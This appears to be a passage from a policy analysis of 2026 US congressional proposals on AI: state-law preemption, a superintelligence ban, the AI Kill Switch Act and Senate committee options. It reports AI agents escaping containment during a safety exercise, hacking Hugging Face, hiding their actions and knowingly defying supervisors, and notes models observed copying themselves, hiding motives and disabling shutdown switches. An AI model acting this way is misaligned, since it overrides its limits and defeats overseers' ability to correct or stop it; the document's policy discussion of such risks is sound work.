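The order has not stopped states from writing frontier safety laws. After Trump signed it, New York finished the RAISE Act, Illinois passed its audit requirement and California expanded its rules. The administration still wants Congress to act. In March 2026 it published a national policy framework, which it said could succeed "only if it is applied uniformly across the United States", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*.

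The White House and its allies in Congress tried again in June to block state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson said a package combining preemption with protections for children and artists would not override every state law on AI or child safety, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026).

### Which Democrats would accept a ceiling

Schatz introduced the GUARDRAILS Act (S. 4216) on 26 March, a week after the White House published its framework. The bill would void the December order and bar agencies from spending money to carry it out, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026). Its five cosponsors are Chris Coons and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, and Andy Kim. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Republicans held the majority.

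The bill sets no AI standards and would not prevent Congress from preempting state laws later. In *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, from his office, Senator Brian Schatz said that Congress has a responsibility to get the technology right, but that Washington should not punish states for protecting the public "in the meantime". That position is compatible with a federal law that eventually replaces state ones. Cosponsoring the bill is evidence that a senator opposes Trump's order, but it does not commit the senator to federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

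Markey looks harder to persuade. He introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act six days after Trump signed the order, and Legisletter lists ten cosponsors. In a 2025 statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he called the Blackburn–Cruz compromise "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and said Republicans were "selling out our kids and local communities". He was attacking a moratorium, though, and may not have ruled out letting strict federal rules replace state laws.

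Cantwell has left more room for a deal, and her view matters most because she is in line to chair the committee. She led the fight against the moratorium, which she called "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Her statement on the December order, the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), objected to its "overly broad preemption" but ended by calling for "a bipartisan national AI framework".

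In 2026 Cantwell and Todd Young, the Indiana Republican from Schumer's old working group, acknowledged the need for a federal standard that takes account of state laws, according to Briefly. Her September warning against replacing state laws with a weak standard fits this position. She seems willing to bargain if the federal rule is strong enough.

Klobuchar has gone furthest toward overriding state AI laws, since she was negotiating a draft that Stan reported would do so. She told Gold that she wanted "commonsense guardrails" and that "we need to act now and not wait", but she did not mention the states in that statement. She may have accepted the clause in exchange for Republican votes, or left it to be settled later in the talks.

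Cruz has been much clearer that he wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Thune's earlier concern for states' rights suggests that some Republicans might settle for a federal law that bars stricter state rules only on frontier safety, but they are unlikely to accept a federal minimum that leaves every state law in place.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that 50 sets of rules would burden AI companies and slow innovation, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported during the fight over the moratorium. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, similarly complained to California legislators that their new audit laws were creating a state-specific system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua.

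The current frontier laws provide little evidence of a serious conflict between states. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to file the same report in two states.

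Different rules also don't always conflict. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Two states' rules conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other. Suppose New York required developers to fix a dangerous flaw within 48 hours, while Illinois required an outside audit before any major change to a model. If the fix were a major change, a developer could not finish the audit in time to meet New York's deadline.

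Neither state has such a rule, but New York's new office can write regulations and California's agencies are working on theirs. Conflict becomes more likely as states move from requiring companies to publish information to controlling how they build and release models. That risk is a better argument for preemption than the current cost of paperwork.

A company cannot easily offer one version of a frontier model in Ohio and another in California, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Federal officials can also use classified information that most state regulators lack. OpenAI backed California's audit laws but on the same day urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

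### The case for keeping state laws

In their letter of 16 September, ARI and 19 other organizations asked the Senate for a "strong floor" that would preserve states' rights to add their own rules. They warned against giving up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed too.

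Their warning is especially relevant while Trump is president, because his administration opposes mandatory rules and CAISI has little money. If Congress set a ceiling and the Commerce Department failed to enforce it, a state attorney general could not enforce a state law instead. Under a floor, California and New York could still sue a company that hid an incident. A weak ceiling would also be hard to strengthen, because senators would probably need 60 votes again.

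States can also try out ideas before Congress adopts them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told The Texas Tribune that state laws could be tested and then serve as the foundation for federal regulation. State lawmakers made the same case against the House's preemption plan in a June letter published by ARI (2026), arguing that it would stop them from responding just as new risks were appearing. Recent state laws give their case some support, since New York adopted most of California's approach and Illinois then added audits.

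But there is still little public evidence of how well these laws work. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Even California's summary may be hard to interpret, because a low number of reports could mean that companies had few serious incidents, that they failed to report them, or that the law's definition excluded most of them. Ziosi (2026) stresses in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country.

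Congress could reduce the risk of a bad trade by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force and an agency has the staff to apply them. It could also make preemption expire, as a bipartisan House draft would after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). And it could let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard. In the chemical plant example, the developer would then have one deadline to meet, and New York could still sue it for missing that deadline.

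## Bans on self-improving AI and superintelligence, and shutdown powers

Rules on testing, liability and incident reports would allow companies to keep building more capable models. Sanders wants Congress to forbid some of those models. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen have raised the idea of a narrower ban on AI that improves itself, and a bipartisan House bill would let companies build powerful systems as long as they can switch them off.

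### Self-improvement, superintelligence and kill switches

A full cycle of recursive self-improvement, with AI building better AI and people hardly involved, would go roughly like this:

1. The AI chooses an idea for improving a model.
2. It writes the code.
3. It runs experiments and judges the results.
4. It trains a new model using whatever worked.
5. The new model starts work on its own successor.

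The fear is that the cycle would keep getting faster. Suppose people need 12 months to build one generation of a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Four generations would take:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months

At the original pace they would take 48 months. Real progress could be slower, because experiments need chips and electricity however good the software is. But in this example the company builds the fourth model in about 45 days, which is as long as Warner's September bill would give the government to test it.

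Some researchers think this cycle would lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks. In Congress, a "kill switch" means the technical ability to stop a model from running and cut off its users. In practice, it is a set of software controls and procedures.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, signs that a model could escape human control would go into a report to the developer and help the government decide what to do next. Under a ban, the same results would mean that the developer had built something illegal. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for giving the government "much-needed situational awareness".

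Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, and by then they may already have broken the law. A workable ban would have to protect a company that discovers a forbidden ability, reports it and stops work.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). Their announcement mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

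The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The first definition is broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence." A model slightly better than people at 51 tasks out of 100 could qualify even if it were very bad at the other 49. Whether a model qualified would depend largely on whether a court compared it with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field.

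The sponsors had begun with a broader definition. Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Requiring a system to outperform people at most tasks makes the ban less likely to cover existing models.

The bill removes much of that leeway by also banning "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors' section-by-section summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, Stan reported.

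Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits. The ban expressly covers deployment inside a company, which Warner's July bill largely does not. It could also apply to an investor who pays for a forbidden system or an engineer who keeps a copy of one.

A separate pause would start immediately for systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. It would cover a model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens of text.

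The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which would give the president a lot of influence over how long it lasted. Trump opposes mandatory rules, but if he refused to staff the department, he would prolong a pause that he presumably likes even less. "Fully staffed" is also a strange test, since many federal agencies have vacancies even in normal times.

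After the pause, companies could build or sell advanced AI only if the department had granted them a charter. Their systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). These requirements amount to licensing, which Warner's July bill avoids. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise the agency.

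Individuals who violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", in the summary's words, which usually means dissolving the company. Reason reported that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who went ahead with a training run knowing it might well produce a forbidden ability could be prosecuted.

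Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the industry's claims, did not. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, he supported a federal AI agency and thought a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, might be necessary. He opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral.

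The sponsors can partly answer the second point, because the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere. But the American ban would take effect whether or not other countries signed. If China kept working on superintelligence, the United States would have given up its own work and gained only some bargaining power. Marcus's position on permanence is easier to defend. A pause that lasts until researchers can show they know how to control such systems would give the same protection in the meantime, and Congress could keep it in place if they never do.

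### Whether the bill would outlaw existing models

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already developed. Its best evidence was the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits.

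Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are better evidence of what a model can do than a press release. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had found for March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, it has raised the pace by more than 50 percent. A company could argue that this is not "greatly" accelerating research, but it would find it harder to deny that AI is being used to "automate" research, since that word, as Reason pointed out, has no such qualifier.

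Supporters could reply that the planned department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected companies to repair some models instead of destroying them. This reply would hold only if a company could legally keep a model while repairing it.

Supporters could also accept the charge and argue that a law that spared today's models would miss the danger. Sanders said in a statement quoted by Stan that when you are racing toward a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal ..." This position is consistent, but it makes the bill far harder to support than one about machines that don't exist yet. Senators should then judge it as a ban on much of the current industry and consider the harm of taking away tools that people already use.

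### Narrower proposals

In his letter, Senator Hickenlooper justified considering a ban on recursive self-improvement as a way to stop AI systems from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them", according to his office. The word "autonomously" suggests he was not thinking of engineers who use AI as a tool.

Van Hollen's version, as Giella described it, would ban only self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls such as kill switches, although the sentence quoted from Van Hollen's letter would have a joint committee examine whether to adopt such a ban. Under this rule, an AI could help build a much better successor if people could still shut the successor down. The rule addresses the danger more directly than a ban on all automated research would, but it requires someone to predict whether a system that does not yet exist will evade control.

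Casar, who helped write the broad ban, now wants a separate, narrower bill. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X a day after METR published its estimate. In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. The bill would block self-improvement until people have better control of the situation.

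When the interviewer asked how this would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The act offers little guidance because, as Reason noted, it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If the skinny bill borrowed the act's clause about automating research, it would leave out the new department and the 20-year prison terms but keep the definition that might cover existing models. A drafter who wanted Republican votes would need to write a new definition.

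### The AI Kill Switch Act

Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) carried a 4 December Associated Press report on Democrats' plans under the tag "AI Kill Switch". The tag almost certainly refers to the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

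The *AI Kill Switch Act* would put the secretary of homeland security in charge, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It would apply to systems whose training and development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It would cover only companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, so a laboratory that had never sold anything would be exempt, however powerful its model.

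Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to:

- maintain the ability to stop a model from running, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down
- report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

The secretary could order a company to use these controls after a covered incident. The order would have to be proportionate, and when writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. Hospitals or power companies may come to depend on a model, so switching it off suddenly could itself cause an emergency.

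Appeals would be quick, but the model would stay off during them. The company would have 48 hours after a shutdown order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to respond, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued. The penalty for defying the order would be up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

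*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face attack and the Commerce Department's clumsy use of an export law against Anthropic. The bill's text may not cover either one. It counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, but OpenAI could argue that it was still running an evaluation.

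The Anthropic case raises a different problem, because the secretary can issue an order only if an incident "has occurred". Officials had found a way past a model's safeguards, which is a warning that someone might misuse it. They would have a weak argument for calling this a loss of control if the model had not yet acted against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. Congress could fix both gaps in a few lines by covering tests that go wrong and letting the secretary act on credible evidence of an imminent incident.

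In other respects the definition is very broad. Unintended conduct counts only if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but a "loss-of-control scenario" counts even if it causes no harm. An AI that pursues a goal its developer did not intend would qualify, and this could include a program that cheats on an assignment. The proportionality requirement would limit how the secretary could respond.

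A shutdown duty also works only if the company can actually shut the model down. Models can resist by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and researchers have already observed models attempting all three, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. A company can cut the power to its own servers, but it can't recall copies that have escaped or weights it has published. The duty would work best in the ordinary case, where a model on the company's own machines starts doing damage and staff need to stop it within minutes.

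Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argued that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't. Another supporter, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, called the bill a step in the right direction but said superintelligence would need more work. A kill switch is compatible with a ban and is much less disruptive while Congress debates one.

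### Three hard cases

A hypothetical frontier laboratory has three AI systems. The first writes 90 percent of the laboratory's code, and engineers review all of it. The second designs training experiments, which researchers approve and run. The third chooses the experiments, writes the code, trains a successor and deploys it, without human approval for any of these steps.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | Hickenlooper's wording | Van Hollen's position, as Giella reported it | AI Kill Switch Act |
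|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code under review | Probably banned | Probably allowed | Allowed unless it could help AI evade controls | Allowed with a shutdown ability |
| Designs experiments | Very probably banned | Unclear | Allowed unless it could help AI evade controls | Allowed with a shutdown ability |
| Runs the whole cycle | Banned | The case he wants to consider banning | Banned if it could help AI evade controls | Allowed with a shutdown ability |

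The code-writing system is the hardest to place under the Sanders–Casar bill. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on programming, and the AI makes programming five times faster. The project now takes:

50 + (50 ÷ 5) = 60 days

The laboratory can do about two-thirds more research in a year. The bill gives no number for "greatly", and it is unclear whether a system that automates programming has automated "the process" of research or only part of it. The engineers' review would make little difference, because the ban depends on what a system has the capacity to do. For the same reason, the bill could forbid the third system even if its owner used it only to answer customers' emails.

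Human review matters much more to a ban on self-improvement, which depends on how little people are involved. This invites companies to keep people in the process for show. If the second system proposed 400 experiments a day and two researchers each spent eight hours approving them, each proposal would get:

(2 × 480 minutes) ÷ 400 = 2.4 minutes

That is hardly enough time to read a proposal, let alone see what could go wrong. A good definition would depend on whether reviewers have the time and knowledge to reject bad ideas, and perhaps on how often they do. Inspectors could check this in a company's records.

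The kill-switch bill treats all three systems alike, so the question doesn't arise. The third system could be left running until something goes wrong, which is reasonable only if the switch still works by then.

### The companies' own limits

On 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed ways to slow down, which give some idea of whether a legal limit could work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

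Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The calculation takes the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. For three words with probabilities of one-half, one-quarter and one-eighth, it is:

Perplexity = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and a developer can follow it during training, before anyone knows whether the model can hack a bank.

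Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he doubted that the measure would work as a limit. He argued in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text.

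Kaplan's objection is a serious problem for a statute because a company could stay within a legal perplexity limit while its model became good enough to run the whole research cycle. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare a model's abilities with a human's, since language models already predict text better than people do. A regulator might still use it to decide which models to examine first, as long as the final judgment rested on tests of hacking, research and other dangerous skills.

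Anthropic's own commitments depend less on measuring how capable a model is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

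The training delay may achieve little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait is a more interesting model for legislation because it applies to the step that completes the self-improvement cycle. If a company produced a new model every six months, the wait would add about 8 percent to each cycle. If the cycle shrank to a month, it would add nearly 50 percent, so it would slow a laboratory most when its models were improving fastest. An inspector could check compliance from the laboratory's computer logs without deciding how intelligent the model was.

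## Which Senate committee should handle AI

Testing rules, duties of care and bans would normally start in a Senate committee, but Democrats disagree about which one should take the lead. Most frontier safety bills now go to the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell is in line to chair. Several senators want a new committee only for AI, either within the Senate or shared with the House.

### Authority over bills

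A Senate committee with authority over a bill can rewrite it and send it to the floor, or block it by never holding a vote. Committees that have no authority over bills can hold hearings, publish recommendations and, if the Senate allows it, issue subpoenas, but their members have to persuade another committee to act on a bill.

Under Senate rules, each bill goes to the committee responsible for most of its contents. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to Commerce, although the Department of Energy would do the testing. The AI LEAD Act went to Judiciary because it deals with lawsuits. A senator who expects trouble in one committee can sometimes write the bill so that it goes to another, for example by replacing a regulator's powers with a right to sue.

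The comprehensive bill Schumer's office has promised would be harder to assign to a committee. If it combined testing, liability and controls on chip exports, Commerce might get all of it, although Judiciary knows more about liability and Banking knows more about export controls. The majority and minority leaders can jointly move to send a bill to several committees. If three committees took six weeks each, one after another, they would need 18 of the roughly 26 weeks Schumer has allowed for drafting AI rules. They could finish in six weeks if they worked at the same time, but somebody would then have to reconcile three versions.

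Schumer can also put a bill on the Senate's calendar without sending it to a committee. A panel with no authority over bills could get its ideas to the floor this way, if he agreed. But the bill would arrive without a markup, so Republicans would have had no chance to change it beforehand.

### Who handles AI now

Giella reported Van Hollen's argument that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. At least nine committees handle a substantial share of AI issues. Schumer's leadership list of 3 December, published by the Senate Democratic Caucus, included no committee chairs, so most of the chairs named below are inferred from seniority, which usually decides who leads a committee.

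| Committee | Main responsibilities for AI | Democrat in line to chair |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI and its parent institute, consumer protection, research | Maria Cantwell, Washington |
| Judiciary | Liability, copyright, antitrust, criminal law | Sheldon Whitehouse, Rhode Island, next in seniority after Durbin, who is retiring |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies, foreign hacking | Mark Warner, Virginia |
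| Banking | Export controls, risks to the financial system | Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts |
| Armed Services | Military AI, the annual defense bill | Jack Reed, Rhode Island |
| Homeland Security | Civilian cybersecurity, the government's own use of AI | Maggie Hassan, New Hampshire, next in seniority after Gary Peters, who is retiring |
| Energy | National laboratories, electricity | Martin Heinrich, New Mexico |
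| Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Jobs, workplaces, medical research | Bernie Sanders, Vermont |
| Finance | Taxes, trade | Ron Wyden, Oregon |

Commerce has the strongest claim to frontier AI safety. Its remit covers interstate commerce and science and technology policy, and it oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Federal Trade Commission, according to a guide for Congress by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Cantwell has also worked with Republicans on AI. In February 2026 she, Hickenlooper, Young and Blackburn reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026). That would make CAISI harder for an administration to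 abolish or reshape, but the bill would not require companies to submit to its tests.

Warner has the broadest program of the likely chairs. His July "Framework for America's AI Future" covers infrastructure, competition, safety and preparing workers (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). Much of that lies outside the Intelligence Committee's jurisdiction, and his testing bill went to the Commerce Committee. As Intelligence chair he could investigate how foreign spies use American models, but he would need Cantwell's help to pass his main safety bill.

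Warren is poised to lead the Senate Banking Committee, according to CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026). At a hearing in June, she said that "Congress can no longer be a bystander" as the risks from AI approach. She and other committee members called for a markup of a bipartisan bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Schumer has since made her chair of the Democratic Steering Committee, which has traditionally recommended senators' committee assignments.

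Sanders is concerned about AI's effect on jobs as well as its safety. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, though they relied on ChatGPT to judge which jobs machines could do. Heinrich helped write Schumer's 2024 roadmap. As chair of the Energy Committee, he would oversee the national laboratories, where Cantwell wants scientists to test models. Reed's influence comes mainly from the annual defense bill. His committee writes it, and other senators may try to attach AI rules to it.

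### A select committee

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has given the fullest description of a new Senate committee. He wrote to Thune and Schumer after a researcher quit Anthropic and warned of an industrywide rush to build AI that improves itself. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* proposes a committee that would start work at the beginning of the next Congress, with members and leaders from both parties. It would have subpoena power and produce "actionable legislative recommendations". That wording suggests other committees would still handle the bills.

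Under his proposal, the committee would hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and critical infrastructure. It would also examine AI's energy demand and how the United States could adopt safeguards while staying in the lead. These subjects overlap with the work of nearly every committee in the table.

Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico joined the call for a select committee in September, saying Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper followed in November with a letter asking the Senate to consider a committee with enough "power and resources". The letter, which his office published, left the membership, leadership and exact powers open. Both senators already sit on the Commerce Committee, so it would be hard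 to accuse them of seeking control of an issue their own committee doesn't handle.

The Senate can create a select committee by passing a resolution, without the House or the president. The resolution would have to settle at least these points:

- how many members each party gets, and who chairs
- whether the chair can issue a subpoena alone
- whether the committee can approve bills, and which ones
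- how much money and staff it gets, and when it closes.

The committee's usefulness could depend on how its seats are divided. Democrats could approve a subpoena on their own if they held eight seats to the Republicans' seven, but they would need at least one Republican vote if each party held six. An even split would make a partisan inquiry less likely, but it would also let Republicans protect the administration. Gallego's word "bipartisan" could describe either arrangement.

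Democrats will have 56 senators but may need 60 votes to pass the resolution, because opponents can filibuster it. Taking bills away from Commerce could be harder still, because if the resolution amended the Senate's standing rules, ending debate would take two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them took part. A select committee that leaves existing committees' powers alone would therefore be easier to create.

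### A joint committee

Van Hollen's joint committee would involve the House from the start. Giella reported that Van Hollen wanted it to develop bipartisan legislation and hear a range of expert opinions, while the standing committees carried out oversight. He did not specify its size, who would lead it or whether it could issue subpoenas.

The idea has outside support. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a joint committee to address the danger of automated AI research. That subject is narrower than Gallego's and overlaps less with other committees' work.

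A joint committee might avoid months of later negotiation between the chambers, because senators and representatives would have heard the same witnesses and debated the same draft. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, which takes longer than the Senate acting alone. The resolution would have to settle whether a senator or a representative chairs the committee and whose rules apply to subpoenas.

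Most joint committees cannot send bills to the floor. The Joint Economic Committee, for example, studies and advises. In June 2024 Heinrich chaired one of its hearings on AI, with a Republican representative as vice chair. The hearing covered topics from automating healthcare paperwork to training language models on the Department of Energy's scientific data (Miller 2024). Such a hearing can educate members of both chambers, but the committee could not follow it with a bill of its own.

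### The standing committees

AI will stay with the standing committees if the Senate does nothing, so this option requires no resolution. Each committee would keep its members, staff, subpoena power and authority over bills. The option also fits Schumer's timetable, under which committee chairs would write the AI rules.

The three designs compare as follows.

| | Select committee | Joint committee | Standing committees |
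|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Gallego, Luján, Hickenlooper | Van Hollen | Several incoming chairs, Cruz |
| Members | Senators from both parties | Senators and representatives from both parties | As now |
| Subject | AI in general, on Gallego's list | AI in general | A part of AI for each committee |
| Subpoenas | Yes, in Gallego's plan | Not specified | Yes |
| Authority over bills | Recommendations only, in Gallego's plan | Would develop bills; power to approve them not specified | Yes |
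| Who must agree | The Senate | The Senate and the House | Nobody |

### What earlier committees achieved

The Senate has often used select committees for subjects that no existing committee was handling well. In January 1975 it created one, led by Frank Church of Idaho, to investigate abuses by the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee exposed spying on American citizens and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Its final report in April 1976 contained dozens of recommendations, but the committee could not send a bill to the floor.

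The Church Committee's main recommendation was a permanent committee that could write legislation. The Senate created the Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976 and gave it authority over both legislation and oversight. Despite the word "select" in its name, it writes a major bill every year. In 1978 it and the Judiciary Committee both worked on the law that required the government to get a court's approval for much of its spying inside the United States. The 1976 resolution also reserved seats for members of four existing committees, including Armed Services and Judiciary, so that those committees would not lose all influence over intelligence.

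Church's inquiry took about 15 months. An AI committee that started in January 2027 and worked at the same pace would report in April 2028, about eight months before the Congress ended. That would be far too slow for senators who expect a catastrophe soon, unless the standing committees wrote bills in the meantime.

A closer technical parallel is the special committee the Senate created in April 1998 to deal with the Year 2000 problem, in which old software might misread dates after 1999. Its seven members examined how ready hospitals, utilities, banks and other industries were. The committee recommended legislation but could not approve it. The Judiciary Committee handled a 1998 law that encouraged companies to share information about the problem, and Commerce handled a 1999 bill to limit lawsuits over it. The division of labor worked well, but the special committee had a deadline nobody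 could dispute and a problem engineers already knew how to fix.

The best precedent for Van Hollen's plan is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with nine members from each chamber. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both floors, and it dominated nuclear policy for three decades. But critics thought it promoted nuclear power too eagerly to regulate it well, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A single AI committee could develop the same problem, especially if its members came to depend on a few companies for technical knowledge and campaign money.

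### The incoming chairs' objections

By 20 November Senate Democrats were openly debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Some incoming chairs feared that a new committee would disrupt years of work. Wyden asked for specifics, and Cruz said that moving the subject to another committee "makes no sense".

The chairs have work to protect, since Commerce has already approved several AI bills, including one to establish CAISI's predecessor in law. A new committee would have to hire staff, learn the subject and perhaps call the same witnesses again. But little of this work has become law, so it is only a moderate argument for keeping the current committee arrangement.

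Wyden's request is fair, because committee chairs cannot know how much authority they would lose until supporters say whether the new committee would approve bills. Cruz has a personal interest too, because he is likely to remain the senior Republican on Commerce. He does support an AI ethics commission to advise Congress, which would leave Commerce's authority intact. News From The States reports that he is among the sponsors of a bipartisan bill to create one.

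Hickenlooper says a select committee "could complement" the others while keeping constant attention on AI. His argument is convincing if the committee only investigates and recommends, but less so if "power" in his letter means power over bills, because two committees would then compete for the same bills.

During Schumer's forums in 2023, Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican in his working group, warned that "claiming pride of ownership" early would make committees less willing to accept the group's bills, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). A select committee that spent a year writing its own plan could meet the same resistance.

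The Senate could avoid much of the trouble by creating a temporary committee with subpoena power, a narrow subject and seats reserved for members of Commerce, Judiciary and Intelligence. The committee could investigate the summer's hacking incidents, which fall within the jurisdiction of all three, while Cantwell went ahead with a testing bill. If Republicans blocked the resolution to create it, the standing committees could still hold joint hearings.

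### Investigations and subpoenas

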